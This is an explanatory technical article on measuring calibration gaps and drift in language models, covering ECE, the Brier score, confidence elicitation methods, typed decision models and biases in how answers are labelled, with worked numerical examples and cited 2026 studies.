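# Using calibration gaps to detect overconfidence and drift in language models

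## What calibration is and how a gap is computed

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a weather service gives a 70 percent chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the forecasts are well calibrated. The same check works for a language model if each answer comes with a probability that it is right. The calibration gap is the difference between the model's average confidence over a set of answers and the percentage it gets right. A model that averages 90 percent confidence and gets 75 percent of its answers right has a gap of 15 percentage points, and anyone who uses its confidence to decide which answers to check will miss more errors than they expect. Developers measure the gap once to look for overconfidence, and at intervals to look for drift, which is a change over time in how confidence relates to accuracy.

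The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score under which forecasters do best by stating their honest probabilities. Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the definition that later work repeats: of the events to which a forecaster assigns a 30 percent probability, 30 percent should occur in the long run. Machine learning researchers became more interested in calibration after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared a small, old image classifier with a 110-layer one. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the old network's confidence and accuracy roughly agreed. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that later families of image classifiers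 were both highly accurate and well calibrated, so greater accuracy does not always bring overconfidence.

### Confidence and outcome

Each answer has a confidence and an outcome. The *confidence*, $p_i$, is a number from 0 to 1 that represents the model's probability that the answer is right. The *outcome*, $y_i$, is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. An image classifier assigns a probability to each label in a fixed list, so its confidence can be read directly from its output. A language model writes free text, in which many different strings can express the same answer, so evaluators must choose a procedure for getting a single confidence number from the model. They must also decide what counts as right.

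Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization*, use "confidence" for the probability that one specific answer is correct and "uncertainty" for the spread of belief over all possible answers. If one model puts 0.5 on Paris and 0.5 on Lyon, and another puts 0.5 on Paris and scatters the rest over fifty towns, both have the same confidence in "Paris", but the second has much more uncertainty. Hu and colleagues also use "calibration" more broadly, for example to describe whether a model asked for random numbers produces each one equally often. The calibration gap concerns only the match between confidence and correctness.

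Perfect calibration means that, at every confidence level $c$, the share of right answers equals $c$:

$$P(y = 1 \mid p = c) = c \quad \text{for every } c \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

We can't check calibration directly at every confidence level, because confidence can take any value between 0 and 1 and a finite test may contain only one answer at 0.8312. Guo and colleagues therefore group answers with similar confidence into bins and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Most practical measures of calibration use some version of this method.

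### The signed gap and the expected calibration error

Take a model that answers 1,000 questions and uses only three confidence levels.

| Confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 510 | 0.85 | +0.10 |
| 0.70 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 100 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.10 |
| All (mean 0.83) | 1,000 | 780 | 0.78 | +0.05 |

The calibration gap, or signed gap, is mean confidence minus accuracy:

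$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)$$

The calibration gap is a model's average confidence minus its accuracy. If a model answers 1,000 questions with an average confidence of 0.83, its confidence figures add up to 830 expected right answers. If it gets 780 right, the gap is 0.83 − 0.78 = +0.05. A positive gap means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) measured this gap for eleven models over several sets of questions. Average confidence was 88 percent and accuracy was 79 percent, a gap of +0.09.

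Terms vary between fields. Medical statisticians call much the same quantity calibration-in-the-large, as in *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies*. Guo and colleagues use "calibration gap" for the difference within a single bin. Some papers, including *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), use it for the difference between the calibration of people's confidence in a model's answers and the calibration of the model's own confidence.

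The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gap across bins, with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\bigr|$$

In this formula, $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\bar{p}_b$ is their mean confidence and $\bar{y}_b$ is their accuracy. For the example, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.07.

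At 0.95 confidence, the model got 60 fewer answers right than its confidence implied, and at 0.50 it got 10 more. The signed gap subtracts the second error from the first, giving 60 − 10 = 50 answers in a thousand, or 0.05. The ECE ignores the signs and adds them, giving 60 + 10 = 70, or 0.07. The ECE can therefore never be smaller than the absolute value of the signed gap for the same answers, and the two are equal only when no two bins err in opposite directions.

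This kind of cancellation occurs in real results. Michael and colleagues asked models to guess a person's age at death and give the probability that the guess would be within a set number of years, then checked those probabilities against US life tables. GPT-o3 averaged 54.1 percent confidence and 54.2 percent accuracy. Its gap was close to zero because its errors at different confidence levels offset each other, but its ECE was 0.029. Claude Haiku 3 averaged 79.8 percent confidence and 53.0 percent accuracy, and its gap and ECE were both about 0.27 because nearly all of its error was in the same direction. The ECE alone would not have shown that direction, so the researchers also report the signed gap.

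The ECE depends on where the analyst draws the bins. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) use ten bins of equal width and warn that the result is sensitive to that choice. Michael and colleagues add an eleventh bin for answers at exactly 1.0, to separate claims of total certainty from other high-confidence answers. In the worked example, a single bin holding all 1,000 answers would lower the ECE to 0.05 because the opposite errors would cancel. Small samples also push the estimate upward. Where the worst case matters more than the average, Guo and colleagues suggest the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.10 here.

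### The reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence, with one point or bar per bin. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (2019) traces the classical form to work by the meteorologists Murphy and Winkler in 1977. Perfect calibration is the diagonal line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Points below the line show overconfidence, and points above it show underconfidence. In the example, (0.95, 0.85) lies below the diagonal, (0.70, 0.70) lies on it and (0.50, 0.60) lies above it. The model therefore overstates its confidence at the top of the range and understates it at the bottom, which a reader can see in the diagram but not from the +0.05 alone.

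Brier published the same comparison as a table, from 85 rain forecasts. When forecasters gave rain a probability of 0.80 or more, it rained about half the time. He concluded that they should adjust their scale. He added that a good match between forecasts and outcomes would not show how useful the forecasts were, because that depends on how often the forecasters used each part of the scale. A diagram alone doesn't show this either, since a point for 600 answers looks the same as a point for 100, so a careful author prints a histogram of the confidence figures next to the diagram.

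### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

In the example, each of the 510 right answers at 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and each of the 90 wrong ones adds 0.95² = 0.9025, for a subtotal of 82.5. The 300 answers at 0.70 add 63 and the 100 at 0.50 add 25. Dividing the total of 170.5 by 1,000 gives a Brier score of 0.1705. Lower scores are better. Brier's original version added up the error for "rain" and for "no rain" separately, so it ran from 0 to 2, twice the modern scale.

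Squaring makes this a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true probability. The proof takes one line. If an answer is right with probability $q$ and the model reports $p$, the expected cost is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on the report, and the first is smallest at $p = q$, so an honest report minimizes the expected squared error. Absolute error lacks this property. With $q$ = 0.8, the average absolute error is 0.32 for an honest report of 0.8 but only 0.20 for a report of 1.0, so a model lowers its average error by exaggerating. The average squared error is 0.16 for the honest report and 0.20 for the exaggerated one. Neither the signed gap nor the ECE is a proper scoring rule.

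The Brier score depends on more than calibration. *ConfidenceBench* put 200 four-choice questions to fifteen models and ranked them by Brier score. Claude Opus 4.6 shared the lowest score, 0.103, although it was underconfident on all four types of question in the test. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also compare each model with a guesser that picks at random and always reports 0.25, which gives it a score of 0.1875. Five of the fifteen models did worse. But a model that always reports 0.5 and is right half the time scores 0.25, which is worse than the guesser's score even though the model is just as well calibrated and right twice as often. A score above 0.1875 therefore does not by itself establish miscalibration, but a score clearly above 0.25 does, because a perfectly calibrated model's expected score at any confidence $p$ is $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored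 0.367, well above that limit.

### Groups of answers and single answers

Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. If the model in the example gives a wrong answer at 0.95, that answer on its own is not evidence of a fault, because a perfectly calibrated model gets one in twenty of its 0.95 answers wrong. Only a wrong answer at exactly 1.0 rules out perfect calibration by itself. Dawid considered it an advantage of this approach that nobody has to know, or even define, the "true" probability of rain on a particular day. However, a calibrated figure guarantees nothing about an individual case.

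A calibrated confidence may not match the model's accuracy on the kind of question a reader cares about. Suppose that half of the 300 answers at 0.70 concern medicine and half concern history, and that the model gets 135 of the medical ones right and 75 of the historical ones. Accuracy is then 0.90 in medicine and 0.50 in history. The bin still has exactly 210 right answers, so it contributes nothing to the ECE, even though 0.70 is too low for medicine and too high for history.

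Anyone can compute a gap for any group of answers, as long as they choose the group without regard to which answers were correct. Dawid compared the average forecast on a set of days picked from a long run of forecasts with the share of those days on which the event occurred. He proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability must expect the difference to shrink to zero as the set grows, however the tester picks the days, provided the choice does not depend on the outcomes. A group chosen by outcome cannot test calibration. The 220 wrong answers in the example have a mean confidence of 0.77 and an accuracy of zero, so their gap is +0.77, but a perfectly calibrated forecaster would also show a large positive gap on its own mistakes. A log of user complaints has nearly the same problem because it consists mostly of wrong answers.

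### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a second model gets the same 780 of 1,000 questions right but reports a confidence of 0.78 on every question. Its signed gap and ECE are both zero, and its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal. Yet its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes this point with a constant confidence of 0.6, and Dawid made it earlier with a forecaster who quotes the long-term frequency of rain every day.

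This model lacks *discrimination*, the ability of confidence to rank right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the share of all possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and chance gives 0.5. The constant model gets 0.5 because every pair is a tie. The original model has 780 × 220 = 171,600 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 74,700 of them and 67,200 are ties, so the AUROC is 0.63.

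Confidence scores can also separate right answers from wrong ones well but be poorly calibrated. *Calibration*, an article on medical prediction models, describes risk estimates that separate patients well but are too high for all of them. A language model that reported 0.9 on every right answer and 0.8 on every wrong one would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but a user who expected 80% of the answers marked 0.8 to be right would find that none were.

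The Brier score responds to both properties, and for the worked example it splits exactly:

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar{p}_b-\bar{y}_b)^2}_{0.0070} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}(\bar{y}_b-\bar{y})^2}_{0.0081} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{0.1716}$$

The first term is the penalty for miscalibration. The second is the credit for sorting answers into groups whose accuracy differs from the overall accuracy $\bar{y}$. The third depends only on $\bar{y}$ and is the constant model's entire score, 0.1716. The original model scores only slightly better, at 0.1705, because its miscalibration penalty cancels most of the credit for sorting. Relabelling its 0.95 answers as 0.85 and its 0.50 answers as 0.60 would remove the penalty and lower the score to 0.1635. The AUROC would stay at 0.63 because the order of the answers would not change.

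Correcting the confidence scores is therefore much easier than improving the ranking, and for some purposes the ranking matters more. Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values for language models on factual questions and found most between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. An operator who withheld low-confidence answers to reduce the error rate to 5 percent would also have to withhold 52 percent of the correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss would still be about 28 percent.

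## Where a model's confidence figure comes from

Evaluators can get a confidence figure from a language model by reading the probabilities it computes as it writes, asking it how likely its answer is to be right, or running it many times on the same question and counting how often the same answer comes back. These procedures are called *elicitation* methods. Each measures something slightly different, so two methods usually give different calibration gaps for the same model and questions.

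### The probability of the answer tokens

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each step it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The probability of a whole answer with tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_m$ is the product of the steps:

$$P(\text{answer}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} P(w_i \mid \text{question}, w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1})$$

On a multiple-choice question, the evaluator reads the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the first token of its answer and takes the largest as the model's confidence.

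In free text, the product of the token probabilities covers only one exact wording of an answer. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to "Paris", 0.3 to "It's Paris" and 0.1 to "The city of Paris". It will answer Paris at least 90 percent of the time, but its most likely string has a probability of only 0.5. Long answers also score lower than short ones, because every extra token multiplies the product by a number no greater than 1. A fixed list of written-out options doesn't fully solve this. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) points out that the probabilities of the options can add up to less than 1, because the model gives some probability to other text.

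This method needs access to token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model has all of them, but many interfaces return only the few most likely, or none. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) looked up the option letters in a list of the 20 most likely tokens. The list included every letter for all queries to Qwen3.5-4B but for only 90 percent of queries to Gemma4-8B, so Delaunay gave the missing letters a very low fixed value. Token probabilities can also be far too extreme. In *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a Gemma model's confidence by this method averaged 0.98, but only 79 percent of its decisions were correct.

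### P(True)

To measure P(True), the evaluator shows the model a question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true". *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) describes a typical procedure in which the model receives its own full response and chooses between lettered verdicts. A program then converts the log-probability of the letter for "True" into a figure between 0 and 1.

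The figure measures how the model rates a finished answer, so it avoids splitting probability among "Paris" and its variants. It requires a second call and still needs token probabilities. Because the evaluator asks about each answer separately, the model can give 0.8 to two answers that can't both be right, which can't happen with probabilities over a list of options.

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (Hedna, 2026) argues that P(True) is better calibrated than the confidence that models state in words, because recognizing a right answer is easier than producing one. *Not One Belief* (2026) tracked both figures through short dialogues and found that they respond to different things. P(True) changed mainly when someone contradicted the answer, and barely moved when the user repeated the question or agreed. Stated confidence changed mostly in one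 model, Qwen2.5-7B, where it followed the length of the conversation rather than the evidence.

### A stated percentage

An evaluator can ask any commercial model for a percentage, because this method needs only the text of the reply. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant and colleagues ask for a whole number from 0 to 100 and explain that 50 means a coin flip and 25 means a random guess among the four options. With that prompt, a smoothed version of the ECE was 0.059 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.115 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, although the Gemini model had the highest accuracy in the test.

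A model's confidence figure is part of the text it generates, and models write some numbers much more often than others. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, gave six models exam questions, math problems and questions about common misconceptions, and asked for their confidence from 0 to 100. The models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible values. The three most common values made up 78 to 92 percent of each model's figures.

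| Model | Commonest figure | Share of answers | Accuracy at that figure | ECE, 0–100 scale | ECE, 0–20 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% | 0.17 | 0.15 |

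The last two columns differ only in the scale that the prompt asks for. Dai and Wang recommend the 0–20 scale, partly because of its lower ECE, but their checks suggest that much of that improvement comes from how the answers are binned. With equal-width bins, GPT-5.2's ECE on the exam questions was 0.082 on the long scale and 0.054 on the short one. With the same number of answers in each bin, the figures were 0.051 and 0.048. The short scale also slightly improved how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

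The models also adapt poorly to unusual scales. When the prompt defined 60 as no confidence and 100 as certainty, the figures clustered even closer to the top. When Qwen3-30B was given a scale from 3 to 38, 21 percent of its figures fell clearly outside the range.

Where token probabilities are available, an evaluator can get around the clustering by reading the probabilities of the digits instead of the digit that the model prints. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does this at the point where the model has written "0." and is about to write the next digit $d$:

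$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

If the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the digit 9, 0.3 to 8 and 0.1 to 5, the formula gives 0.88. The result can be any value from 0.05 to 0.95, so a model that is right 99 percent of the time will look slightly underconfident however certain it is.

Other details of the prompt matter too:

- **Timing.** *Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked for confidence before and after the model solved each problem. The later figure was generally better calibrated, but for Claude Sonnet 4.6 it was slightly worse on trivia and much worse on logic problems.
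- **Number of candidates.** *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) recalls a 2023 experiment by Tian and colleagues in which GPT-4 gave either one answer with a probability or four. Asking for four lowered the ECE on two question sets and raised it on a third.
- **Tone.** *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) put a short remark of criticism or approval before the question. Stated confidence went up and its correlation with the token probabilities went down. Telling the models to match the two made no significant difference.

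Listing the possible answers can change the gap more than any of these, because it also changes accuracy. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested GPT-4o on short factual questions from SimpleQA, first without answer options and then with one right and three wrong options. With the options, ECE fell from 0.450 to 0.037 and accuracy rose from 35 to 73 percent. If nearly all of the error was overconfidence, mean confidence hardly moved, from about 0.80 to about 0.77, and the gap shrank mainly because the options made the questions easier. On the easier TriviaQA questions, the options raised ECE slightly, from 0.071 to 0.083.

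### A verbal phrase

A model can express doubt in words, as people often do. The evaluator asks it to choose from a list of phrases, or collects the hedges in its ordinary prose, and then assigns a number to each phrase. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) compares this method with stated percentages, token probabilities and repeated sampling. It cites earlier evidence that confidence figures taken from phrases are often better calibrated than those from other methods that need only one text reply.

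The weak point of verbal confidence ratings is the conversion from phrases to numbers. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) space seven phrases evenly from 0 for "very low" to 1.0 for "very high", which makes "high" 0.83. If a model says "very high" for a set of answers and gets 92 percent of them right, this mapping makes it overconfident by 8 points. If the analyst had set "very high" at 0.92, the gap would be zero. The gap therefore depends partly on the numbers the analyst assigns to the phrases. Seven phrases also allow only seven levels of confidence.

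### Agreement among repeated samples

An evaluator can also run the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and use the share of runs that give the most common answer as the model's confidence. This method needs only the model's text output, but 50 samples take 50 times as much compute as one. When answers are free text, someone must also decide which ones count as the same.

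Agreement measures how stable an answer is, so a model that has learned a misconception will repeat it in every run and score high. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 samples that 53 participants in a graduate computing course drew from three GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, the largest model's average agreement was 0.89, but its majority answer was right only 48 percent of the time, a gap of +0.41. Even when at least 80 percent of the samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time.

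Ding found the same pattern in a smaller check of Claude models, with ten samples for each of 48 questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had an average agreement of 0.94 and an accuracy of 0.58. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was slightly more accurate, at 0.63, and had a lower ECE, at 0.24 compared with 0.35 for Opus 4.7.

Some of this agreement depends on an answer's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer across all orders for only 35 percent of questions. With four options, agreement also can't fall below 0.25, even if the model guesses at random.

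Ding also tried three methods on the same 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini. The ECE was 0.30 for agreement, 0.32 for stated confidence and 0.39 for P(True). With so few questions, their order could easily be due to chance. The stated confidence result covers only 39 questions, because the program couldn't extract a number from the other 11 replies. On a set of competition math problems, it extracted a number from just 3 of 50 replies. Missing figures can distort the calibration gap if the model tends to leave out its confidence on hard questions.

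### Base models, instruction tuning and the chat format

A base model has only gone through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. Developers then use post-training to turn it into an assistant that follows instructions, and they wrap conversations in a chat format that marks what comes from the user and what from the assistant. Earlier studies had found that base models are better calibrated than the assistants built from them, but they had always tested the assistants in the chat format, so nobody could tell whether post-training or the format was responsible.

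Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat format. They tested six open-weight models in three ways: the base version, the instruction-tuned version with a plain prompt, and the instruction-tuned version in the chat format. The questions came from MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, and the confidence figures were the token probabilities of the four answer letters.

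| Model | Base ECE | Instruction-tuned ECE | Instruction-tuned, chat format ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

Instruction tuning raised the ECE of every model, by 0.131 on average, which roughly tripled the error. The chat format added another 0.027. Calibration worsened even as accuracy improved, by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and another 1.1 with the chat format. The comparison can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed to these changes, because the released models combine all the stages of post-training.

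These ECE figures include the probabilities of all four options, not only the most probable one. When the four probabilities add up to 1, mean confidence is 0.25. Exactly one option in four is correct, so the signed gap is zero however badly calibrated the model is, although ECE still detects the miscalibration.

### The same answer attributed to the model or to the user

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues then asked the models directly how confident they were in each of the four options in turn. One version of the prompt put the option in the assistant's turn, as if the model had just given that answer, and the other put it in the user's message. The next table gives the average ECE of the six models, with the base versions for comparison.

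| Setting | P(True) | Stated percentage | Verbal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Instruction-tuned, answer attributed to the model | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Instruction-tuned, answer attributed to the user | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Attributing an answer to the model raised its average confidence in that answer by 0.158 with P(True), 0.181 with percentages and 0.268 with phrases. ECE rose by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. The effect varied widely between models. With phrases, Qwen3 30B's ECE rose by 0.436, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose by only 0.025, which was not statistically significant. The effect also appeared on math problems, questions about misconceptions and exam questions without listed options. GPT-5.2's ECE also rose, by 0.077, 0.087 and 0.113 for the three methods.

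The researchers call this an "ownership bias" and contrast it with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users. To counter it, they present the model's answer as part of the user's message when asking for confidence. This takes no extra resources and lowers the ECE with all three methods, but it doesn't fully repair calibration. With P(True), the average ECE is still twice that of the base models.

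The experiment has two limitations. The researchers wrote the answers into the assistant's turn, so most of them were wrong answers that the model might never have chosen. The wording also changed along with the speaker, from "your answer" to "the answer". The results therefore show that the framing as a whole matters, but not how much of the effect comes from whose turn the answer appears in.

Because the models rated each option separately, their figures for one question didn't have to add up to 100 percent. Depending on the method, the totals averaged 198 to 315 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to the model, and 135 to 243 percent when it attributed them to the user. One option in four is right, so the first range means a signed gap of about +0.25 to +0.54 per option. An ordinary test, which scores only the answer the model prefers, could give a much smaller gap for the same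 model.

### Typed decision models

A typed decision model returns probabilities instead of text. The caller supplies a situation, a question and a list of options, and the model computes a probability for each option in a single pass. These probabilities always add up to 1, so an answer's probability isn't split among different wordings, and the caller doesn't have to extract a number from a reply. TypeSafe AI introduced this kind of model with Jev, which is available only through an interface. Convai Innovations released Laya, a model with open weights.

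These systems also return a separate field called "confidence", and the field doesn't always mean the same thing. For $k$ options with probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_k$, Brom and Weigang list three formulas:

$$c_{\max} = \max_j p_j \qquad c_H = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln k}\sum_{j} p_j \ln p_j \qquad c_J = \frac{k\,c_{\max} - 1}{k - 1}$$

The confidence figure $c_{\max}$ is the probability of the most likely option. $c_H$ is based on entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over all the options. $c_J$ rescales the top probability so that an even split gives 0 and complete certainty gives 1. Laya returns $c_H$ as "confidence" and $c_{\max}$ under another name. Jev returns $c_J$.

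Delaunay works through an example with three options that have probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043. The confidence figure is 0.896 if it is the top probability, 0.632 under the entropy formula and 0.844 under the rescaled formula. Only the top probability is meant as the probability that the answer is right, so only it should be used to calculate a calibration gap.

The error from using $c_J$ by mistake is easy to work out. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

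$$c_J - c_{\max} = -\frac{1 - c_{\max}}{k - 1}$$

A perfectly calibrated model whose top probability averages 0.80 is right 80 percent of the time. With three options, its average $c_J$ is 0.70, so it seems underconfident by 10 points. The false gap is 20 points with two options and about 2 points with ten. Changing the number of options would therefore change the gap even if calibration stayed perfect.

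For a fixed number of options, $c_J$ ranks answers in the same order as the top probability, but $c_H$ may not when there are three or more options. For example, probabilities of 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 have a higher top value than 0.59, 0.41 and 0, but $c_H$ is 0.14 for the first set and 0.38 for the second. The choice of formula can therefore change discrimination as well as calibration.

Jev uses another formula for questions with ordered levels, such as a severity rating. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) reports that this formula measures how far the probability spreads from the most likely level, so probability on a distant level lowers confidence more than probability on a neighboring one. Delaunay's three probabilities would give a confidence of 0.78 if they belonged to three ordered levels with the most likely at one end.

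The probabilities also depend on how the question is presented. Imperatrice and colleagues gave Jev a classic puzzle about which of two statements is more probable. It chose the right answer in all 500 trials, but its average probability for that answer was 0.936 when the answer came first and 0.865 when it came second. The calibration gap therefore moved from −0.06 to −0.13 with no change in accuracy.

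Rounding adds a smaller problem. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026) found that Jev returns probabilities to two decimal places, an undocumented limit. Under ordinary rounding, 0.996 becomes 1.00. A single wrong answer with a probability of exactly 1 would normally rule out perfect calibration, but a wrong answer reported at 1.00 may have had a slightly lower probability before rounding.

Calibration differs widely among these systems. On the decisions in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, Cygnet had an ECE of 0.026 and Jev had an ECE of 0.068. Vega-27B's ECE was 0.266 because its confidence averaged only 0.51, while its accuracy was 0.78. The probabilities from OpenAI Decisions were also underconfident, and its own confidence field gave even lower figures, with an ECE of 0.139.

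### When a change of method looks like drift

A calibration gap depends on both the model and the method used to elicit its confidence. A change in either can change the gap, and a chart of the gap over time doesn't show which one changed.

Delaunay found a clear case in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. Version 0.40.13 computed the confidence field of typed decision models with the entropy formula, and version 0.40.16 used the rescaled top probability. For the probabilities in the example above, the update would raise reported confidence from 0.632 to 0.844, even though the model, its probabilities and its answers would be the same. Anyone plotting the field would see confidence jump by 21 points while accuracy stayed level, which is also how growing overconfidence would look.

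Small changes to a prompt can do the same. Suppose a developer asks GPT-5.2 for a percentage at the end of each conversation, and later moves that question into a separate request that quotes the answer. The answer is then in the user's turn instead of the assistant's. In the test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, that difference changed average confidence by 0.112. A developer who saw a drop of that size might conclude that an update had made the model more cautious.

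A developer also can't avoid the problem by using the one best prompt everywhere. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) compared five prompt styles on questions about cause and effect, and none gave the best calibration across all models and datasets. Asking one model to reason step by step lowered its ECE on three datasets but didn't consistently improve its AUROC.

Detecting any form of real drift requires a fixed elicitation method. If the method has to change, the developer can run both versions on the same questions with the same model, and the difference between the two calibration gaps is the effect of the method. For typed decision models, it also helps to store the full list of probabilities, because $c_H$ alone isn't enough to recover the top probability when there are three or more options, although $c_J$ and the number of options are.

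## How answers are judged right or wrong

A model's confidence is easy to collect, but measuring a calibration gap also requires judging whether each answer was right. Benchmarks come with answer keys, but deployed products usually don't, so their developers rely on expert reviewers, later events such as a loan default, user complaints, or a second model that grades the first. Errors in these judgments distort the measured gap. If they understate accuracy by 10 points, a perfectly calibrated model will look overconfident by 10 points.

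### Late and missing labels

Expert labels are expensive, and many outcomes take time to observe. A bank learns months after its decision whether a borrower has defaulted, and a hospital may wait for laboratory results to confirm a diagnosis. According to *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), measured accuracy is only out of date unless the delay or the choice of labeled cases depends on the model or the outcome, in which case it can also be biased.

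Unbiased labels can still arrive too late to help. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a classifier whose precision, the share of its positive predictions that were right, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. When labels were available instantly, an alarm that monitored precision went off soon after the decline began. When labels were delayed by a week, the alarm lagged by several simulation steps. With delays of months or years, which are realistic for mental health outcomes, it never went off.

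Developers therefore watch substitutes for the outcome, such as a model grader's scores or changes in the inputs. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found only two sources that monitored changes in the relation between inputs and correct outcomes. Most drift monitoring tracked inputs or predictions, which can change without a loss of accuracy or stay the same while accuracy falls.

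### Disputed answers and random audits

The labels a product collects often come from answers that users disputed or staff escalated. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, each with a confidence of 0.80, and 8,000 are right, so its calibration gap is zero. Users dispute 5 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones, and experts check every disputed answer. Only 400 of the 1,600 checked answers are right, so the gap measured from them is 0.55.

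| Group | Right | Wrong | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answers | 8,000 | 2,000 | 10,000 | 0.80 |
| Disputed | 400 | 1,200 | 1,600 | 0.25 |
| Undisputed | 7,600 | 800 | 8,400 | 0.90 |
| Random 5% of undisputed | 380 | 40 | 420 | 0.90 |

From the disputed answers alone, the gap seems to be 0.80 − 0.25 = +0.55. This apparent gap can also change while the model stays the same. If a new button makes complaining easier and users dispute 10 percent of the right answers, accuracy among disputed answers rises to 0.40 and the gap falls to +0.40, which looks like an improvement in calibration.

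The last row of the table shows the correction. Experts also check a random 5 percent of the undisputed answers, and the analyst counts each of these 20 times because it stands for 20 answers. The 380 right answers then represent 7,600. Adding the 400 disputed answers that were right gives 8,000 out of 10,000, so the gap is zero again. Without this weighting, the 2,020 checked answers would give an accuracy of 0.39 and an apparent gap of +0.41. A smaller audit is still unbiased, but it is noisier. At 5 percent, one more wrong answer in the audit lowers the accuracy estimate by 0.2 percentage points, and at 0.5 percent it lowers it by 2 percentage points.

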